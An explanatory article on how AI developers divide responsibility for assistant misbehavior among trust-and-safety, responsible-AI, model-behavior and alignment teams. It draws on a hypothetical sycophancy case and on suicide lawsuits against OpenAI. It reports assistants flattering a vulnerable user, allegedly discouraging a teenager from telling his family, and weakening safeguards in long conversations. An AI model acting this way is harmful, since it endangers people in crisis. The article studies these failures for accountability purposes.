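# Trust-and-safety, responsible-AI and alignment teams inside AI developers: who owns an assistant's misbehavior

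## The teams involved and what it means to own a failure

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer people in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks for them. Their developers divide the work of keeping them well behaved among several teams. Trust-and-safety teams write the rules for users and act on accounts that break them. Responsible-AI teams review products for unfairness, exclusion and other social harms. Model-behavior teams decide how an assistant should speak and act. Alignment researchers study how to make models, including models more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend.

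All these teams deal in some way with assistant misbehavior, meaning conduct by the model itself that harms or misleads people, or that goes beyond what anyone asked of it. It counts as misbehavior whether or not the user broke a rule. This causes a lot of trouble in practice, because many of the systems for handling harm online were built to deal with users who break rules.

Suppose a man who has hardly slept for a week tells an assistant that his family is conspiring to hold him back, and that he plans to quit his job and stop seeing his doctor. The assistant praises his courage and tells him that few people see their own lives so clearly. The flattery, at least, is realistic. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it had made the assistant fawn on its users. The man's sister finds the conversation and writes to the company. Which team should get her letter?

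People on different teams would each have a point about this reply, and each would repair something different. Someone who works on policy enforcement would see a person at risk and would want to detect such conversations and steer people in them toward help, but would have no grounds to suspend the man's account because he broke no rule. An ethicist would say that a product that agrees with everybody does the most harm to people who are ill or alone. A product designer would consider the reply bad work, even if many other users enjoy replies like it. An alignment researcher would see a model that learned to win approval when its developers wanted it to help, and would worry about the same habit in a model with more power to act.

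Published documents also differ on which team this failure belongs to. It is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, list it among the behaviors that responsible-AI work should train out of a model. Anthropic covered it alongside suicide and self-harm in a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, which opened with the work of its Safeguards team, Anthropic's name for trust and safety. At OpenAI, the closest match is a research team for personality.

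### Where the four functions came from

Trust and safety began with content moderation on social platforms. According to Kelley and colleagues, for most of the field's history moderators acted after harm had happened, taking down posts that users had flagged or answering legal requests. The field has since moved toward building protections into a product's design. It thinks in terms of attackers, such as scammers and harassers, and defenders who try to stop them. The 43 experts in the study worked on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. In all five areas the trouble normally starts with a person who means harm, but the sister's complaint involves no such person.

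Responsible AI grew out of the ethics offices that large technology companies set up in the later 2010s, after systems that scored people or recognized their faces turned out to work worse for some groups than others. Google published its AI principles in 2018, and Microsoft opened its Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Responsible-AI teams typically work from a set of principles, such as fairness and transparency, and review products against them before launch. Kelley and colleagues call this an "upstream" approach and note that many trust-and-safety jobs look much like responsible-AI jobs. OpenAI's closest equivalent seems to be the team described in its job listing *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*. That team studies the effects of models on society, including what happens when people treat an AI as if it were human.

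Model-behavior work grew out of chatbot design. The voice assistants of the 2010s had writers who scripted jokes and apologies and could change any line they disliked. Nobody scripts a language model's lines, so a designer can only describe the conduct the company wants and help build a training process that tends to produce it. The job has therefore shifted from writing toward machine learning. In its listing for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* on the Personality & Model Behavior team, OpenAI places the role under post-training and asks for experience with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

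Alignment research started further from any product, among people who worried about how to control machines more capable than their makers. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on people's choices between pairs of behaviors, and this alignment method later became an ordinary way to turn language models into assistants. An alignment team today may therefore work on both future dangers and the current product. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that publishes research on honesty and on following users' intent, and also brings promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys. One example is training a model to confess, after it answers, where its answer fell short.

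### What a team can change

A team's options for dealing with the man's conversation depend on its levers, the things it can change to alter an outcome. Some of these levers act during post-training. A model is first trained to continue text of every kind, which does not yet make it an assistant. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good replies and rewards the replies that people, or other models acting as judges, rate highly. The model tends to repeat whatever earns reward, so if the judges rate flattery highly, it learns to flatter.

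There are six main levers:

- The usage policy sets out what users may do with the assistant. A new clause gives the company grounds to act against a user and leaves the model as it was.
- Classifiers are models that score messages for a given kind of content, such as self-harm. A high score can lead to a warning, a human review or action on the account. Under Anthropic's usage policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, the company may also block or modify the model's outputs when an input breaks the rules.
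- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of each conversation. Staff can rewrite it quickly, though a model may follow it imperfectly.
- Training data and rewards shape the model's dispositions. They reach deepest, and a change usually has to wait for a new version of the model.
- Evaluations are tests of what the model does. They repair nothing by themselves, but a failure that no test measures can easily pass unnoticed.
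- The release decision settles whether a model goes out. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the gravest risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

A stricter usage policy would not help the man. A self-harm classifier might catch his conversation if he wrote something that resembled self-harm, but he spoke only of his job and his doctor. That leaves changes to the model itself, and there is some evidence that they work. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked for personal guidance. Anthropic also used the work in creating training data on relationship guidance for two newer models. One of them, Claude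 Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. This is the company's own measurement. The two versions differ in more than one batch of data, so the improvement may have other causes, but a change to the rules for users could not have produced it.

Developers can use several safeguards against the same harm. Anthropic says it addresses suicide and self-harm through training, detection and response. OpenAI describes "layered safeguards" for people at risk, starting with models it has trained since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to answer with empathy. This makes sense as safety engineering because one layer can catch what another misses, but it also means that every layer has partly failed when a bad reply gets through.

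### What an owner is

In risk management, a risk owner is a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". This definition comes from a 2009 vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*. ISO's later guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, do not include the term among their eight definitions but keep a clause on assigning roles, authorities, responsibilities and accountabilities. In a paraphrase of that clause by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, *ISO 31000:2018 5.4.3*, top management identifies the individuals who have both the accountability and the authority for particular risks.

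Owning a failure requires both the authority to fix it and accountability for it. A team with only authority has little reason to put the problem ahead of other work, while a team with only accountability takes the blame but can only recommend fixes. The Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, a guide for public bodies, makes a related distinction between risk owners, who are accountable for a risk, and control owners, who run the measures against it. The person who maintains a self-harm classifier is a control owner, and can do that job perfectly while the assistant keeps flattering people the classifier was never built to detect.

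For an AI assistant, then, the owner of a failure is the person or team that has the authority to fix it and the duty to answer for it. Four questions show whether a given failure has one:

1. Who would see it?
2. Who holds the lever that fixes it?
3. Who can stop a release over it?
4. Who answers for it afterwards?

The standard definition of ownership includes the ability to change the assistant's behavior and the duty to answer for it. The owner also needs a way to find failures, because an assistant has far more conversations than any staff could read. Finally, the owner needs the power to stop a release, because developers replace their models every few months and a team that can only fix a model after launch will always be one version behind.

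A failure can have no owner even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. The sister's letter probably goes to a support desk, where nobody can change how the model is rewarded in training. The researchers who can change that may never hear of the letter, and if they do, they have to decide whether one conversation is an accident or part of a pattern. Whoever signs off the next model will look at the existing tests, and perhaps none of them includes a sleepless man with a grievance.

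Unclear ownership is a common complaint in companies that use AI. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed fifteen professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose employers had built AI into their core business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that worked in silos. Three held the AI's provider or developer accountable, which leaves open who is responsible inside the companies that make the models. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks and did not study the large AI developers, so their findings are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

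### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson of Princeton University described this difficulty in government. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the meaning of responsibility. He argued for judging individuals by causal and volitional criteria, meaning roughly whether a person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether that person acted knowingly and freely.

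Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software. Her paper *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for what it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisited these barriers for machine learning. Blaming the computer is especially tempting with a language model. No employee wrote the sentence that praised the man's courage, so "the model did it" is literally true but useless, because employees chose the data and the rewards that made such a sentence likely.

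Some philosophers doubt that joint action makes individual responsibility as hard to pin down as Thompson suggested. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that "in principle" conclusions about missing responsibility are too quick and come mostly from a faulty method of analysis. This objection has force for AI companies, where it is probably rare for nobody at all to be responsible. It seems more common for responsibility to be divided among teams. One team answers for the wording of a policy, another for the accuracy of a classifier, and a third for how much users like the product, but none answers for the reply that the man received.

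Thompson and Nissenbaum were mainly asking whom to blame after the event. Risk managers ask who is responsible before it, which is easier to answer. A company may never be able to divide the blame for a bad reply fairly among forty people, but it can decide beforehand which of them has to fix the next one.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

Neither company's team names correspond neatly to the four functions. OpenAI's arrangement has to be pieced together, largely from undated job listings. Some may predate July 2026, when the company merged safety with research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The listings also show how the company describes itself to applicants, not which team prevails when they disagree.

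Subject to those cautions, OpenAI's listings describe four teams with distinct jobs. The Product Policy team writes and enforces the rules on use (*Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*). The Integrity team builds the systems that detect harm and respond to it (*Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity*), and the Intelligence and Investigations team looks for new kinds of misuse (*Abuse Investigator*). The Model Policy team, part of the larger Safety Systems group, writes the rules for the model's own replies on sensitive subjects such as mental health (*Model Policy Manager*).

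Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals last revised in May 2026, makes the Safeguards team responsible for preventing dangerous use of the models. It makes the Alignment team responsible for ensuring that the models do not cause harm on their own and that they behave in line with Claude's constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Research* page lists five teams: Alignment, Economic Research, Frontier Red Team, Interpretability and Societal Impacts.

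| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Product Policy; Integrity; Intelligence and Investigations | Safeguards |
| Responsible AI | Closest match: Trustworthy AI | Closest match: Societal Impacts |
| Model behavior | Personality & Model Behavior (post-training); Model Policy (Safety Systems) | No team of that name among the five research teams; the roadmap puts the model's conduct under Alignment |
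| Alignment research | Alignment Science | Alignment; Interpretability |

In March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, which combines Societal Impacts with Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which looks for the limits of what the models can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder, leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Its stated purpose is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning, and its findings are also supposed to inform what the company does. The Institute is therefore well placed to notice a failure, but the announcement gives it no say over training or releases.

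Anthropic's distinction between dangerous use and the model's own conduct is the clearest that either company has drawn, but the sister's complaint doesn't fit it neatly. Her brother was not using Claude dangerously, so under the roadmap his conversation is a matter for Alignment. Yet in the wellbeing post, Anthropic puts Safeguards in charge of how Claude handles conversations in which people look for emotional support. Safeguards also has some say in how the model behaves. In an account of the team's work, Anthropic lists "influencing model training" among its tasks, along with writing and enforcing the usage policy, though influencing training is less than deciding it. The roadmap is a list of priorities rather than an organization chart, and Anthropic writes there that its goals require people to coordinate across reporting lines. The overlap may therefore mean that both teams are watching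 conversations like his, or that each team assumes the other is doing so.

Testing is divided in a similar way. Anthropic has Safeguards test models in depth on subjects the usage policy covers, and it promises in the roadmap to assess Claude's general patterns of behavior separately, in alignment assessments. A usage policy wouldn't obviously cover flattery about a man's decision to quit his job, so an alignment assessment is more likely to catch it than a Safeguards test.

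At OpenAI, more teams could plausibly claim the letter. Integrity is hiring people to identify interactions that may encourage self-harm. Model Policy covers mental health, Personality & Model Behavior studies emotional intelligence, and Alignment Science works on honesty. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* advertises a second personality role, on the team that trains the company's agents. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* advertises for someone to coordinate across research, product, legal and policy, tracking risks and mitigations through each launch, but it doesn't give that person the power to retrain a model or hold one back.

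OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has a section that allocates responsibility to legal entities but does not assign any failure to a team. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the Californian law, as it applies to models in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, with its board of directors, is responsible for compliance in the European Union. The framework covers only severe harm, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its closest category to flattery is harmful manipulation, by which OpenAI means things like influence operations and election interference.

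Other developers' frameworks have the same focus. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including risk governance, and all twelve frameworks concern catastrophic risks. A company can have a detailed plan for a model that helps someone build a weapon and still have to work out who should handle the sister's letter when it arrives.

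## How policy-enforcement teams work, and why they can miss what the model does

If the sister's letter got past the support desk, it would probably go to the team that enforces the usage policy. They already read troubling conversations, have software that finds them, and can act the same day. But their methods were developed for policing users, and the sister is complaining about the assistant's reply.

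### From a written rule to a closed account

Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the company's usage policy. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account of the team's work, staff assess a possible harm along five dimensions (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy) and consider how likely and how widespread it would be. They also bring in outside specialists in fields such as terrorism, child safety and mental health, try difficult prompts on the model, and check the output against the policy. Before the 2024 US election, one such exercise looked for cases where Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner that sent people with election questions to a reliable source, which worked around the model's fault without changing the model.

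Classifiers then check live conversations for violations. Anthropic builds its classifiers by giving Claude models written instructions or training them further for the job, and it can run several at once, each checking for a different harm. Because they process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), they must use little computing power, and they must work without interfering with harmless conversations. To find known images of child sexual abuse, the company uses an older method, comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with a database.

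When a classifier raises an alarm, software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic calls this response steering and gives the example of a user who seems to be producing spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, the software stops Claude from answering. Staff also investigate patterns of violations and can warn the account holder or, in severe cases, close the account.

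OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes human review in more detail. When software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding messages and looks at the user's behavior over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. The reviewer may dismiss the case, send it for a closer look, or find that the user broke a policy or may carry out an act of violence. If the offense calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately and may close the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

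Every outcome on that list concerns the user. A reviewer may well notice that the assistant's answer was terrible, but OpenAI doesn't describe a decision to refer a wrong answer to the people who train the model. The company does say, in general terms, that it strengthens its models in response to what it observes.

### How far Safeguards reaches into training

Anthropic has described a more definite path from enforcement to training. Its Safeguards staff and the fine-tuning teams, which do post-training, discuss which behaviors Claude should and shouldn't show. When tests or classifiers find harmful output, Safeguards can work with those teams on the system prompt or on the reward models that score replies during training. Safeguards also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organization, on how a model should respond when someone brings up self-harm. Safeguards passed the results to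 the training team so that Claude wouldn't refuse to talk or misread what the person meant.

This is far more than a social network's moderators could do, since they could delete a post but not retrain its author. Still, the fine-tuning teams make the change, and Anthropic does not explain who prevails if those teams have other priorities.

Before a release, Safeguards tests the model with plain violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Another model grades the answers, and people check the grading. These tests have changed at least one launch. When Anthropic was preparing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the evaluations suggested that spammers could use it, so the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Those measures were a sensible response to spam, but they were aimed at users rather than at the model's own behavior.

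### The user as the wrongdoer

Anthropic describes Safeguards as a team that identifies misuse, responds to threats and builds defenses, with experts who know "how bad actors try to break them". This description fits a spammer, who deliberately uses the model as a tool. Closing the spammer's account ends the harm or at least makes it more expensive. The rest of the process follows from this focus on bad actors. The policy lists forbidden uses, the reviewer asks what the user intended, and the penalty falls on the account.

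Enforcing policy against accounts fails when the account holder is the one being hurt, like the man who has not slept for a week. Suspending him would take something away from him when he is already isolating himself, and the model would still give the same answer to the next person who wrote as he did.

Until recently, OpenAI's human review followed the same division. In August 2025, OpenAI described a small team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and the company might refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. There is a good case for that choice, since people in despair may stop confiding in an assistant that might call the police. But the company described no other human review for those cases, in which users got a hotline number from a model trained to answer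 kindly.

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026 is closer to the kind of case the process was built for. According to Michigan Public (2026), families of the victims allege in seven federal lawsuits that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after the shooter's account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". If they are right, detection worked but somebody made a bad decision at the last step, so the failure has a fairly obvious owner. The families also claim that ChatGPT itself is defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her toward real-world help. Calling the police might have prevented the shooting, but it would not have corrected ChatGPT's replies.

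OpenAI staff had encountered the problem of vulnerable users years earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. In 2020 the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions, and distraught users wrote on forums that they needed theirs to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her colleagues argued over whether Replika should keep its access. The two companies eventually parted, and in 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid developers from using its tools for adult content, although the original concerns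 had been users' dependence and the model's dangerous replies. Krueger told the reporters that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26. No court has yet ruled on their allegations about OpenAI's conduct.

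In passages quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), the family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age. By the family's count, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did.

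The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for Adam's parents, alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped an exchange with him, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text and once declined to draw a public figure for him. It also alleges that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations and would have found a clear pattern of escalation. A photograph that Adam sent on the day he died, which the family regards as plain evidence of his plan, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

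A confidence score estimates how closely one message resembles a category of content, not how much danger the writer is in. Only 6% of the flagged messages scored above 90%, and more than half scored 50% or lower, so a company that acted only on near-certain messages would have ignored most of them. But hundreds of flags on one 16-year-old's account are strong evidence taken together, even if no single message is conclusive, and a simple weekly count would have shown that the flags were increasing. The figures do not establish whether any employee saw the flags, but the litigation may.

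The lawyers also blame the rules for the model's own behavior. Until May 2024, they say, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. It then told the model to give users a space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, they allege, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. They attribute all this to a desire to keep people chatting, but that motive is unproven. The old rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is different from a frightened teenager asking for comfort. Flat refusal is a poor answer to a person in despair, and Anthropic and ThroughLine also wanted a model that would keep talking. But once a developer tells the assistant to stay in the conversation, much more depends on what it writes next, and the people who train it have to provide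 protection that a simple block used to provide.

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy and argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it. The company also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. This defense relied on the enforcement team's assumption by treating Adam as a user who had broken the rules.

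Both sides' counts could be accurate, because an assistant can recommend a hotline a hundred times and still write something dangerous in the next message. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged Adam from telling his family. His earlier suicidal thoughts may weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but they also make him the kind of user OpenAI had built its safeguards for.

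The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, joined the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Adam's father had opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the cases, and in August he approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

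The San Francisco Focal reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 1. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from product-liability law. Under that law, a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects in a product.

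### What OpenAI's investigators were looking for

Hill and Valentino-DeVries offer a likely explanation for why nobody acted when the system flagged Adam's messages. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child-exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In risk-management terms, OpenAI had a control, the classifier, but no evident risk owner whose job was to look for the people whose messages it flagged.

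The list of targets makes sense for a team hired to catch offenders, because each item on it has a culprit outside the company. When a chatbot feeds someone's delusions, the team has no such culprit to investigate, and the user may be very happy with the chatbot.

OpenAI therefore learned of the trouble from puzzling emails that Altman and other leaders began to receive in March 2025. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this was how the behavior got "on our radar". OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and automated monitoring, yet an early warning of a fault in the model came from emails to its chief executive, so a complaint like the sister's letter may be a better way to detect such faults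 than it looks.

The reporters later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These are only the cases the reporters found, so they don't show how common such crises are.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about people in crisis and admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. It said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated its severity too low.

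OpenAI did not explain why the training wears off. It is probably because a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far as well as on its training, so hundreds of intimate messages influence the next answer. Short test conversations would never reveal this. Edelson PC points to figures in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions on single-prompt tests, but scored 73.5% on newer tests with several rounds of conversation. The newer tests may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. The lawyers also charge that OpenAI knowingly hid the weakness, which they infer from these numbers and the timing of the post.

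Enforcement has a similar weakness when classifiers judge messages one at a time. Anthropic had already built software to find attackers whose conduct looks wrong only in aggregate, such as those running an automated influence campaign. It summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together. A person's slow decline over several weeks is also visible only when interactions are viewed together.

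OpenAI has since worked on the problem. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. That month, a Stanford lab directed by Nina Vasan compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Vasan was impressed by GPT-5's advice but told the Times that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI and the lab may have tested different versions of the model. Early in 2026, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

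By May 2026 OpenAI was also using safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next. It reported that its measure of safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves some attention because a mistaken note about someone's state of mind could affect unrelated conversations.

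### What changed, and how many people it concerns

After the lawsuit, OpenAI began using detection to help flagged users by giving them better replies, without penalizing them. In September 2025, the company announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and followed safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests. By late October, it was rerouting sensitive conversations.

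The company also started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which can now reach a human reviewer, and it introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's. In rare cases, when software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, though it does not show them the conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI added a similar feature for adults, who can name a friend or relative whom the company may notify (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

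In its October 2025 post, OpenAI also estimated how many users were in trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries used a figure of 800 million weekly users to calculate that the first row of the table represents about 560,000 people. The same calculation gives the other totals.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
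| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can shift the estimates substantially, and that any system that catches a useful share of them will also flag many people who are fine.

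Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the 1.2 million people with suicidal plans or intent, and wrongly flags just 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so roughly one flag in eight would be right. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the company would need almost 38,000 full-time reviewers. Real systems can rank cases and send only the most serious to a person, and they surely do. But at this scale, no human will read what most people in distress write, and the only reply they get will come from the model.

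That makes changes to the model more important than the alerts. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in live use by 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. On a deliberately hard set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI defined an acceptable reply with help from clinicians, and the clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The improvement is believable, but its exact size depends on who judges the replies.

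OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Before that, a model could have done badly on both and still passed the standard tests. In its August 2025 post, the company had described a case much like that of the man in the sister's letter. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock, and ChatGPT, taking this for play or answering with curiosity, subtly encourages him. OpenAI planned to update the model so that it would bring such a person back to reality. The company had recognized the failure as the model's, and its plan for the case included no enforcement action.

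Eight state attorneys general have since made the same kind of complaint, suing OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Their examples include a chatbot that encourages delusions and fails to discourage suicide. They also treat sycophancy, which OpenAI's own training had produced, as evidence that the company was working to make people dependent.

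One of the newest private suits concerns events that took place after OpenAI had made most of its changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that the boy began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the chat logs bear this out, the retrained model failed and the new searches missed it. The parental alerts work only if a parent has linked the accounts, and Habib's father told reporters that the family had never worried about the technology.

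## How responsible-AI offices review products, and what Microsoft's 2023 cuts removed

Enforcement teams usually learn of a failure after it has hurt someone. Responsible-AI offices get involved while engineers are still building the product, so the sister's complaint more naturally belongs with them. But they mostly give advice to people who have a launch date to meet.

### From principles to a release

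Companies with a responsible-AI office tend to follow the same steps. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes them in some detail.

A review starts from the company's principles. These are too general to apply directly, so Microsoft turns them into requirements in an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. A team that wants to release an AI product then writes an impact assessment that describes what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about the product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. The team tests for the risks it identified, adds safeguards and tests again.

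Microsoft sends riskier products to specialists on its Sensitive Uses team. It calls a use sensitive if the use or its foreseeable misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. In the same year, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

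A review helped shape the design of Copilot Health, an assistant that answers medical questions. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI worried that people would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team therefore designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions. The man who had not slept for a week needed this kind of change in how an assistant conducts a conversation. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate Copilot Health, and Microsoft released it to a limited group of American adults in May 2026.

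The last step is sign-off, when central staff at Microsoft check that the product team has dealt with the risks appropriately. In describing this step, the company reports how many reviews it did but not how many products it stopped, and it doesn't explain who prevails when a reviewer and a product manager disagree. Those omissions matter because reviewers' advice often isn't followed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

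### Writing a rule and designing with it

Someone also has to work out what a rule requires of a particular product. Microsoft's website pairs its principles with questions for designers, such as how a system might be designed to include people of all abilities. A designer with a deadline may need help answering that question.

Suppose a company adopts a rule that its assistant must not encourage unhealthy dependence. The designers still have to decide whether the assistant should remember what a user confessed yesterday, whether it should bring up the sister the user mentioned last week, and what it should do in the fourth hour of a conversation at three in the morning. A lawyer could approve the rule's wording in an afternoon, but designing the behavior might take months and require people who understand both loneliness and software.

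Microsoft used to have an ethics and society team for this second job. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (March 2023), a former employee said that people would look at the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how they applied. The team's job was to show them how, and "to create rules in areas where there were none."

One of its tools, a role-playing game called Judgment Call, helped designers imagine the harm a product could do while they could still change it. Players write reviews of the product from the point of view of the people it affects. A player assigned the role of a user's worried sister could have raised the concerns in her letter before the product launched.

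### How Microsoft closed the team

The ethics and society team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven people, and most of the others moved elsewhere in the company.

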